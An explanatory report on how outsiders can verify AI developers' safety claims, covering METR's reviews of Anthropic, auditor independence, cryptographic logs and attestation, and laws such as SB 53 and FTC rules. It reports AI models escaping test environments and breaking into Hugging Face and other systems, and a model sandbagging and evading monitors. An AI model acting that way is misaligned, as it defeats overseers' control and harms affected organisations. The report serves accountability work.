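Confirming the numbers would not show how much difference they make. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled both steps. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly understates the effect. The effect is small because other research continues while pretraining waits. The 14-day wait matters more if Anthropic keeps it up, because it applies again to each new model. In the group's model, keeping it throughout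 the period of fastest progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

These forecasts are uncertain, and they measure something other than the purpose Amodei gave for the delay. Six weeks could be long enough to fix serious security weaknesses even if it hardly slowed AI progress, but the evidence for that is also inside the company. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in such a close race, which may fairly describe what Anthropic gives up. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, judges the 14-day wait by the danger he sees and calls it inadequate.

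In April, Mowshowitz had himself promised to admit publicly that he had misjudged Anthropic if it ever paused "for an extended period, in a way that is importantly costly". He did not say how long or how costly the pause had to be, so he and Anthropic could reasonably disagree about whether six weeks is enough.

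## How outside auditors and technical checks can reveal hidden conduct

Records inside Anthropic could show whether it really delayed a training run by six weeks, but outsiders can't see them. Most promises about safety and security are hard to check for the same reason. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap in the company's biological-weapons filters that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Testing the filters on Anthropic's public products would not have revealed the gap, which the company itself disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report.

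When a company doesn't volunteer such facts, an auditor can examine its records, technical checks can make those records harder to falsify, and employees can report what they saw.

### A proposal for auditing AI developers

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and dozens of co-authors, examined how developers could make claims that other people can check. It recommended ten mechanisms, including outside audits, bounties for people who find flaws, audit trails, secure hardware and better measurement of computing power.

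Brundage now works at AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing. In January 2026, he and his colleagues proposed that auditors verify a developer's safety and security claims and also judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. A developer that promised very little could have its claims verified and still fall short of the law or industry best practice.

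The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. Auditors would examine the whole company, because a model that passes every test can still be stolen, or can cause harm inside the company before its release. They would need access to staff, governance records, training processes, the model's internals, and records of how the company divides its computing power. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement.

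The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. For example, a company might promise that only twenty named employees can open a model's weights. At a low level, an auditor might read an access list that the company supplied. At a higher level, the auditor might extract the list from the system and interview the people who run it. At the highest level, the auditor would also have to rule out serious deception, such as a second copy of the weights on an undisclosed server.

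Brundage and colleagues consider level 1 the peak of current practice and recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Level 2 gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's word. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. For now, a company determined to deceive its auditors could probably succeed.

An audit can also go out of date within days. A security audit done in March doesn't cover a data centre the developer opens in May. The proposal therefore calls for auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and for the conclusion to lapse when those conditions change.

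Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that evaluate AI companies, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits. But the proposal calls for a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, like the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies.

### What METR learned inside Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the closest existing example, although METR has said in the past that it did not claim to have audited anyone. In 2025 it reviewed a pilot report on the risk that Anthropic's models would sabotage the company's work. METR received an unredacted critique by one of Anthropic's teams and asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions that the report's argument depended on, but it could not publish the answers.

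METR's later reviews were more critical. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report rated the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research as very low. METR (2026) replied in May that it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and poorly framed, and one missing answer had been counted as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

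In August Anthropic reported a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that finding for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with it as their best guess, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

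The reviewers also read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report would have been too optimistic, with no way to know it. The reason for the low rating also matters, because a conclusion that rests on limited capabilities may not hold for the next model.

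Jurkovic and colleagues read only the internal version of the report, so they could not compare it with the logs and tests it described. METR had more evidence for its project inside Anthropic, to which it devoted the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff between 12 August and 29 October. The team interviewed employees about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, headcount and computing power. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

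That access showed that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the company's August report. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it put its central estimate just below 2 but considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

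The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2. But Anthropic's scaling policy has a threshold for AI that fits two years of progress into one, so a reader would want to know how close the estimate was to it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed their early-warning threshold.

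Preparing for an outside review can also reveal facts before the reviewers read anything. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and in July reported three incidents in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff collecting transcripts for METR in August noticed a set that the search had missed, and found a fourth incident in it. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Nobody had hidden the fourth incident, but it might have stayed unknown if staff had not been collecting transcripts for METR.

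### Who decides what the public sees

On 15 October, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The team has six members, who work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬 (2026) explains in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that their access is close to that of Anthropic's own risk team and that the company cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. However, Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive information, and METR's access depends on an agreement with the company.

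The acceleration assessment that METR published three weeks later shows that a company can withhold a lot even without a veto. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions and indicate where a redaction mattered. Anthropic said it redacted the material because it could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

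OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but points out that they give evaluators selected access, while Altman had promised employee-level access in September. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling a separate pledge that companies made to the White House. The table compares the terms of three of these projects.

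| | METR's October review of Anthropic | METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Apollo's project at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | The internal Risk Report | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems |
| The company's control | A veto and a right to redact, neither of which it used | A right to redact any non-public information | A right to request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
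| What evaluators can disclose about redactions | That there were none | Whether their findings depended on redacted material | How redactions affect their conclusions |

Redactions can undo much of an audit's effect on a company's behaviour. Suppose a developer could gain 30 by skipping its security checks, would lose trust worth 90 if outsiders found out, and has a 10% chance of being caught. An auditor who would uncover half of the otherwise hidden cases raises that chance to 55%. The expected loss is then about 50, so the developer runs the checks. If the developer can suppress half of what the auditor finds, the chance falls to 32.5% and the expected loss to about 29, which is less than the gain, so it skips the checks. The auditor's right to say that a redaction matters restores some of the deterrence, because readers can guess that the hidden part is unfavourable.

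Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to simply verify. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, adds that published evidence lets other scientists judge the evaluators and makes it harder for a company to hire a friendly evaluator.

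Some of the evidence in METR's November assessment could be risky to disclose, because details of how a company doubled its pace of research could help its rivals do the same and make the race more dangerous. Other facts carry much less risk. For example, a rival would learn almost nothing about how to train a better model from the share of computing power that a company gives to safety. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped this part of the project midway, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

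A company has less influence over an evaluation that covers several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and none of the four could veto the public report. METR described the assessment as a pilot and did not design it to hold the companies robustly to account.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

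An auditor who needs a company's goodwill has a reason to be lenient, even if the contract lets the auditor publish anything. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the most polluting types of factory had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe a two-year experiment on this system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group carried on as before. In the other, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers remeasured some of the same chimneys to check the auditors' readings, and in the second year the auditors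 earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors often reported a figure just under the limit for factories that had broken it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a reading that broke the limit. The factories they visited also polluted about 0.2 standard deviations less than the comparison group, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest sites.

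The experiment shows that a profession can misreport on a huge scale when its clients can hire someone else. It also suggests that honest audits can change conduct, at least where a regulator reads them and can punish what they reveal. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much each contributed.

AI evaluators face different pressures. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Because its work depends on that access, losing it may be as serious as losing a fee. One member of the team had also received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's project at OpenAI resembles ordinary contract work.

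In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people are too close socially to Anthropic's, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The last objection is clearly right. Whether METR is too dependent on Anthropic is harder to settle. METR has published findings that embarrass Anthropic, including the miscounted survey answer, but it has also agreed with the company's overall conclusion each time, possibly because those conclusions were correct. Only a review by someone Anthropic did not choose would help show whether they were.

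Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold shares in the company. Reforms like Gujarat's would go further. Developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could use it to pay evaluators and assign them to developers. Random assignment would be difficult while so few teams can assess a frontier model, but a draw between two or three qualified teams would still prevent a company from choosing the most lenient one. A second team could also repeat part of each audit. This works best for facts such as who accessed the weights or whether a filter was running, which can be checked again much as an engineer can remeasure a chimney's emissions. It works less well for judgments such as whether a model's risk is "low", because two honest teams may disagree about the same evidence.

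An industry standards body could run such a system. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one that would test advanced models before release, according to CNN reporting cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea came from a July essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That organisation is private, but American brokers generally have to join it, and it can fine or expel them.

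Whether an AI testing body could do the same matters more than how well it tests. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour by themselves. Someone also has to tell the right people about a failed test and require the company to fix the problem. If developers fund the body and appoint its board, it may come to depend on them as the Gujarat auditors depended on factories. Elon Musk has suggested instead that rivals test one another's models. Rivals have the skill and motive to find faults, but they also have reasons to exaggerate them and to look for trade secrets.

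### Fingerprints, logs and secure chips

Some technical checks let outsiders rely less on the honesty of companies and auditors. The simplest is a hash commitment, which uses a hash function to turn any file into a short fingerprint. With the common function SHA-256, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Anyone with the file can compute its fingerprint, but nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

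Suppose a developer writes "Pretraining starts on 20 November" in its plans in September. It publishes the fingerprint of that sentence but keeps the sentence secret. In January it announces that it delayed training for safety reasons, and releases the sentence as proof. Anyone can then compute the sentence's fingerprint and check it against the published one. If the original plan had been 1 January, the developer could not claim it was 20 November, because the altered sentence would not match the published fingerprint.

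A rival could discover the secret early by trying every date of the year until one produced the right fingerprint. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the sentence and keeping that number secret until it reveals the sentence. A dishonest developer could also publish 12 fingerprints for 12 different dates and later reveal only the most flattering one, so outsiders need a register of every fingerprint it has filed. Even with a register, the check proves only that the text existed in September and has not changed, and doesn't show that the developer ever intended to follow it.

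A tamper-evident log applies the same idea to a series of records. The fingerprint of each entry depends on the entry and on the fingerprint before it. Suppose a log records who opened a model's weights on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and an auditor receives Wednesday's fingerprint. If the company later deletes Tuesday's entry, the remaining entries no longer produce the fingerprint the auditor holds. Web browsers rely on public logs of this kind to catch fraudulent website certificates. If the fingerprints are arranged in a tree, it takes about 20 of them to prove that one entry is among a million. But a log can't reveal an event that nobody recorded, such as someone opening a copy of the weights on a server outside the system.

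Secure hardware can show which software a computer was running, through a process called attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. As the software loads, the chip takes a fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with the key. An outsider checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. If every server that ran Claude, including those that contractors used, had been required to attest that the biological-weapons filters were loaded, the gap would have shown up long before eleven months had passed.

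Nvidia has offered attestation on its leading AI chips since the H100 generation, and Apple uses a similar method to show iPhones what software its AI servers are running. But in October 2025 academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to recover secret keys from modern Intel and AMD server processors, which let them forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the company that owns the data centre can get much more easily than a stranger can. Attestation therefore protects customers against outside hackers better than it protects the public against a dishonest developer.

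Auditors can use estimates of training compute to check whether a company's chips could have done the training it reports or denies. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (a number the model learns) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second could finish this training in about 17 days.

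Suppose the developer claims it did not train this model during a six-week pause. The cluster could have finished the job twice in that time, so counting chips can't show whether the claim is true. But if an auditor can account for 90% of the chips' time, the remaining 10% equals about four days of the whole cluster's time, a quarter of what the training run needs. The developer could still have started training the model, or used chips the auditor didn't know about.

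The auditor also has to know that the other 90% of the work was what the records describe. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. An inspector could later repeat a short stretch of the training and check whether it produces the same result. The method is still at the research stage. One difficulty is that different chips round numbers slightly differently, so an honest repeat may not match exactly.

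| Check | What it proves | What it misses | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | A document existed by a certain date and has not changed | Whether the document was true | Ready to use and almost free |
| Tamper-evident log | Nobody altered or removed an earlier entry | Events that nobody logged | Routine for website certificates, and transferable to AI companies' records |
| Hardware attestation | A particular chip loaded particular software | Other chips, and attacks by the chip's owner | On sale, but unsafe against an owner who tampers with it |
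| Audit of computing records | Roughly how much computing a company could have spent on each project | Undeclared chips and false labels | Feasible now for an auditor with inside access |
| Repeating parts of a training run | The records match the training that took place | Training on undeclared chips | Research |

In the dispute over OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power for superalignment, a tamper-evident log of chip use would have let an auditor confirm that nobody had later altered the hours recorded for each project.

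### Staff as witnesses

Some facts, such as an executive's spoken warning to a safety team, leave no useful record, and only the people in the room know them. Auditors also need staff to tell them what to look for, because they can't request a log they have never heard of. The public learned that OpenAI's superalignment team was short of computing power from people who had worked with it.

OpenAI once made such disclosures expensive. In May 2024 *Vox* reported that departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the report, Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause, and OpenAI released former employees from it and promised not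 to take their shares.

The following month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to set up a way to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to punish employees who went public after those channels had failed.

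California's SB 53 has since created some protection, but only for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and only when they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or has broken the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel. An accountant who discovered that a safety team had received 1% of the company's computing power instead of the promised 20% would not qualify, because the accountant's job is not to assess or manage those risks. Breaking the promise also may be neither dangerous enough nor illegal.

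A whistleblower's account can also be wrong, because one employee sees only part of a company and may have a grievance. An evaluator with inside access can check the account against the records before anyone publishes it. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI makes this harder, because Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. That keeps rumours out of the reports, but it also gives OpenAI influence over whether Apollo can publish facts that only OpenAI's staff can supply. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, however, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

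## Laws that hold developers to their own statements

Evaluators and employees can publicise a developer's broken promise but cannot punish the developer for it, whereas a state can if breaking the promise is illegal. California's SB 53 requires each large developer to write its own safety framework and follow it. Brookings, a US think tank, describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into enforceable public accountability.

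### How SB 53 turns a policy into a duty

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its strictest rules to "large frontier developers". Such a company has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and together with its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous year. (A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text needs only about a seventeenth of that computing.)

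The framework must address catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model providing expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

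| Section | Main rule | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|
| 22757.12(a) | Publish a framework on ten topics and comply with it | The text, but often not the compliance |
| 22757.12(b) | Publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days | Both versions and the stated reason |
| 22757.12(c) | Summarise risk assessments and their results when releasing a new model | The summary, apart from redactions |
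| 22757.12(d) | Send the state a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Nothing |
| 22757.12(e) | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about following the framework | The statement, but seldom the facts behind it |
| 22757.13 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
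| 22757.15 | Pay up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity | Any lawsuit |

The ten topics include danger thresholds, outside assessors and the security of unreleased weights. The law does not set the thresholds or require anyone to hire an assessor. But if a developer writes in its framework that it will run a certain test before every release, skipping the test is a violation. The Attorney General would have to prove only that the developer did not do what it had written, not that the model was dangerous.

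Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, so a customer or rival who spots a violation has to persuade the Attorney General to act. The maximum penalty is also small, at $1 million, or about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law covers. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and exempted false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

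### The missing risk tiers

The first public accusation came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had broken its framework by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project said this rating required safeguards against misalignment that the company had not put in place. As Fortune (2026) reported, OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently over long periods, which it believed the model could not do. It conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

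That dispute depended first on an unclear standard, and then on an ability outsiders could not easily measure. The Midas Project's next accusation, in September, was much easier to check.

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated it as its framework under SB 53. It covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For most of them, OpenAI describes three tiers. For example, a tier 1 model gives a hacker little more than public sources would, while a tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

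OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project looked for the tiers in the system cards and found none, as Forlini and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. Anyone could repeat the search using only public documents:

- In SB 53, the rule that a large developer must publish, with each new model, the results of the risk assessments it made under its framework.
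- In OpenAI's framework, the statements that it estimates risks using tiers and publishes details of its assessments in system cards or other reports.
- In the three system cards, the absence of any tier.

Outsiders could check this promise without a leak or inside access because it concerned what OpenAI would publish, but they would have needed the company's own records to check its promise of 20% of its computing power.

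OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and published the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity and describes abilities close to tier 3, so an informed reader could work out the missing cyber tier.

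The new framework's loose wording also helps OpenAI. Forlini and Nolan report that the company committed to assigning a tier in all four categories, but OpenAI writes only that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It has not defined any for harmful manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory.

The gap is hardest to defend on loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of that risk, so readers cannot infer the missing tier from it. In the new framework, a tier 2 model can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI reports in Astra's system card that, when testers pushed it to, the model could underperform on purpose without being noticed and could sometimes evade internal monitors. The company writes at length about Astra's alignment but does not say whether it considers these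 capabilities tier 1 or tier 2.

The tiers matter because OpenAI says it reviews them when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether it followed its own procedure. OpenAI may have assigned tiers without publishing them, which could violate the requirement to publish a compliant report, or it may never have assigned any, which could violate the requirement to follow its framework. The omission is clear, but whether it is illegal depends on how a court reads "where appropriate and practicable". If a court found one violation per release, OpenAI would pay at most $3 million. OpenAI had updated Astra's system card several times by 29 September, but its change log lists no added tiers.

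California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has since opened a formal investigation into OpenAI over a different matter. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the end of September, Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena and said his office was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

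California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. In his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. His office's summaries of the subpoena and the lawsuit do not mention the risk tiers.

### Why a developer may write less

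A company bound by what it writes can reduce its legal risk by writing less. Suppose a careful developer promises to run 20 named tests before each release, and each test has a 5% chance of going wrong or running late. On average, the developer will miss one test per release and could owe up to $1 million for it. If it had promised only to run "appropriate" tests, it could miss the same test and owe nothing. A careless developer that runs three tests could make the same vague promise and be equally safe from a fine.

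ARI points out that SB 53 does not stop a company from writing, in effect, that it does almost nothing about these risks because it thinks they are unimportant. A company can also drop a stronger promise by publishing a new version. It would have to justify the change, but the law does not require a good justification.

A company can cover a required topic while committing itself to very little. OpenAI, for example, writes in its framework that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", a promise it could keep without ever consulting an outside assessor. OpenAI also says that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements, and it keeps that document separate from the one it wrote for regulators. Anthropic likewise separates its voluntary policy from its legal one, according to the website TensorFeed. Keeping the more demanding policy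 separate lets a company set ambitious goals without risking a fine whenever it falls short, but the Attorney General may be unable to enforce that policy.

It is hard to say how much of this caution SB 53 caused. Stelling and colleagues found companies making their frameworks less specific in 2025, before the law took effect. OpenAI moved its legal commitments to a new document three months after the Midas Project's first accusation, but it had another reason to, since the document also serves as a public summary for European regulators. The fines are also too small to worry a large company, although a headline about breaking the law may hurt it more than the fine. Raising the maximum back to $10 million would deter more violations but also give lawyers more reason to remove specific promises.

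Supporters of SB 53 accept loose frameworks for now because they doubt that legislators could write good detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the dilemma that regulating too early may lock in ineffective practices, while regulating too late leaves society exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and makes them disclose evidence that can inform later laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for such a fast-changing technology. The case for loose rules is stronger for thresholds that nobody yet knows how to set than for simple facts. California could require every developer to state which tests it ran and who outside the company checked them without deciding which tests are best.

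### What New York, Illinois and the European Union add

A law can reduce a company's incentive to make vague statements by requiring them to include certain content, by requiring the company to report events regardless of what it has promised, or by requiring an outside audit.

New York's legislature first took a more direct approach. The version of its RAISE Act that ARI described in 2025 would have required developers to have reasonable safeguards and barred them from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, whether or not their own frameworks included those duties. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the law much closer to California's. From January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours,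 with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

Incident reports depend less on a company's choice of words, because the law defines what it must report. A narrow definition can still leave out serious events. In California, a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or catastrophic harm. The term also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The late amendments narrowed several categories to incidents that cause harm. Nobody was reported hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report it.

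Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect in January 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. An auditor could read OpenAI's internal assessments and ask whether it had assigned the missing tiers. But if an auditor checks only whether a company followed its own framework, a company with a vague framework will pass very easily.

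The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice deals with vagueness more directly. It calls for companies to define measurable tiers for the same four risks that OpenAI's framework names, so a framework without usable tiers would fall short even if the company followed it faithfully. OpenAI's public document has no tiers for harmful manipulation, though the fuller version that the company must give the EU's AI Office may have some. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

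| Law | Required content | Incident reports | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Ten topics, with no minimum standard | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None required |
| New York's RAISE Act | A published safety framework | Within 72 hours | No audit required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | A published safety framework | Required | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
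| EU Code of Practice | Four named risks with measurable tiers | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Outside evaluators, with exceptions, and review by the AI Office |

The Code also has weaknesses. Companies may decline to sign it and show compliance in another way, as Meta did. The public may see only summaries of the documents that the AI Office receives in full, so European citizens depend on officials to notice a gap like the one the Midas Project found.

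In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, and supported the stronger versions in New York and Illinois, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Its requests included independent audits. A company that expects audits in Illinois anyway loses little by asking for them in California, and its rivals would have to accept them too.

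### False claims and puffery

Much older laws against deceiving customers apply to AI companies whether or not they have published a framework. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices throughout the United States. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for objective claims before making them, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*.

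The FTC has used this power to enforce voluntary promises since the 1990s. In 1998 it accused GeoCities, a web-hosting service, of sharing users' personal information without permission after promising not to, and the company settled. The case did not depend on a law telling GeoCities what to put in its privacy policy. SB 53 applies much the same idea to safety frameworks, but also requires developers to write them.

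Deception law generally does not cover puffery, which is a company's praise of itself in terms so general that no reasonable customer would treat them as fact. In 2000 a US appeals court ruled that "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza.", the slogan of the pizza chain Papa John's, was puffery on its own. Nobody can measure "better" without knowing in what respect. "We care deeply about safety" would probably count as puffery for the same reason, but "We test every model for biological risks before release" would not, because the tests either took place or did not.

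A developer that makes the specific claim therefore takes on a legal risk that a developer making the vague claim avoids, even if the first is more careful. SB 53 creates the same incentive, but here a company can avoid the risk by praising itself vaguely as well as by staying silent. Vague praise can still attract customers who take it more seriously than a court would.

Many claims fall between these examples. Brinsa notes that words such as "sandboxed", "monitored" and "aligned" can be harmless embellishment in one context and a testable claim in another. If a salesperson tells a bank that an AI agent runs in an isolated environment, and the agent turns out to have internet access, the bank can point to a specific false statement. The same description in a speech about the future of AI would be much harder to sue over.

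Even a specific promise may fall outside the law if it does not affect what customers buy. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes is unlikely to have chosen it because its developer promised to pause work on a dangerous future model. Breaking that promise might deceive few people as consumers, even if it harmed everyone.

### The federal and state cases

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Officials said the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. On 14 October the FTC served OpenAI and Anthropic with civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas. It asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company.

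These demands let the FTC examine hidden conduct that scorecards and system cards don't cover. Investigators could compare what a company told customers in June with what its staff knew at the time. But receiving a demand does not mean that a company has done anything wrong. When the FTC confirmed the investigation, it had not said whether it was considering a case for deception, unfairness or both. To prove unfairness, it would need more than general anxiety about AI. It must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits don't outweigh it.

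If the FTC finds deception, it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence. Instead, it seeks an order banning the conduct, and can seek penalties if the company breaks that order. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had broken a 2012 order on privacy. Such an order could give an AI developer's promise far more force than SB 53 does, because the FTC would help decide the wording.

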